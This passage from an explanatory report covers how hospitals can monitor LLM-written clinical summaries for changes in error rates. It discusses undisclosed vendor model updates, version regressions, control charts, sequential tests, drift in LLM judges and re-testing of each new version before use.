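A measured rate can become outdated when the vendor updates the model, a department adopts a new note template, the hospital starts treating sicker patients, or clinicians begin to skim the drafts.

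A hospital may not know that its model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly tests of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The tests recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its next piece of text, and the results suggested that undisclosed changes were widespread. A change in these probabilities does not necessarily make a model's answers worse.

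A model's performance can also vary while its name stays the same. In July 2026, *GardenBench* (2026) tested several models on the same tasks every day. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest accuracy, almost 75%, on July 26, but scored below GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 a few days earlier and the day after. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had altered GPT-5.6 Sol after release. This change may explain part of the variation, but other models' scores also fluctuated, so some of it was probably chance.

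A new version of a model can be worse than the one it replaces. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive versions of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Across 40 comparisons, scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance alone, and almost half of the changes were for the worse. On a test of truthfulness, new versions scored an average of 3.1 points lower.

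In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, upgrading the language model made the notes significantly better overall, partly because the new model wrote longer notes and omitted less. But among the new model's notes, longer ones tended to have more wrongly added statements (errors of commission). A hospital that tracked only hallucinations could have seen its rate rise even though the notes improved.

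### A monitoring plan

Stanford's ChatEHR, an assistant built into the medical record, already has several parts of a good monitoring plan. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that each automated task has its own test set with answers from clinicians. The ChatEHR team reruns the test when a vendor updates or retires a model. It also periodically extracts some of the test patients' records again to check whether the data reaching the model have changed.

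The team checked summaries from a 10% sample of chat interface sessions from September to December 2025 for unsupported claims. It estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the record) per summary, or 2.33 unsupported claims in total. These averages do not show how many summaries had no errors.

Shah and colleagues also add clinicians' corrections to the test sets. This keeps the sets current, but a hospital should keep those cases separate when it calculates a rate, since clinicians may comment mostly on outputs they dislike.

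A hospital could start with a random sample of 100 summaries a week, which would take about 17 hours to read. At a rate of 4.8%, about five would contain an error. A control chart plots the weekly count against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the expected value, so here 12 or more summaries with an error would trigger an alarm. If the rate stayed at 4.8%, chance would cause a false alarm about once in six years. If the rate doubled to 9.6%, the chart would have a 25% chance of detecting the change in any one week, so detection would take four weeks on average. At 1,000 summaries a day, about 1,300 more summaries would contain an error in those four weeks than at the original rate.

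A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in general as a trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms. A cumulative chart detects small, lasting changes better. For example, the hospital could add up each week's excess over six errors, never letting the total fall below zero. Counts of 8, 9, 8 and 9 would bring the total to 10, although none of them would trigger the first chart.

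If a hospital ran an ordinary significance test every week at the usual 5% level, it would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm within 14 weeks, even if nothing had changed. Sequential tests are a better choice because they account for repeated testing. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes one that also adjusts how often humans check the outputs as results come in.

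If an LLM judge does some of the checking, a change in its results could come from the judge or from the product. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge regularly score a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. Suppose the judge flags 10% of new summaries in May and 13% in June. If it also flags more of the fixed set in June, the judge has changed. If its results on the fixed set are the same, the product or the patients have probably changed. Physicians still need to label some new outputs, because the judge may be less accurate on the new summaries than on the old ones, as Fiedler found when judges assessed different models.

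Each new version needs a full re-test before clinicians use it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic gates that block an update if it fails set standards. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. The permanent set lets the hospital compare the old and new versions directly, and the fresh set can reveal problems with patients or templates missing from the old cases. The hospital should also re-measure the checker's accuracy and start a new control chart.

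The smaller the change the hospital needs to detect, the larger the re-test must be. It would need about 450 independent summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4.8% to 9.6%, and about 5,600 from each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 4.8% to 6%. Running both versions on the same patients can reduce these numbers, because the differences between patients largely cancel out.

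Frequent updates also limit what a hospital can learn about rare errors. A hospital that checks 100 summaries a week would need almost six years to collect the 30,000 error-free summaries required to exclude an error rate above 1 in 10,000. If the vendor releases a new version every three months, the hospital can check only about 1,300 summaries from each version, which is enough to exclude a rate above about 1 in 430 if none contains an error. Twenty hospitals that used the same version and pooled their samples could reach 30,000 in 15 weeks, although clustering of errors within hospitals would raise the number needed.
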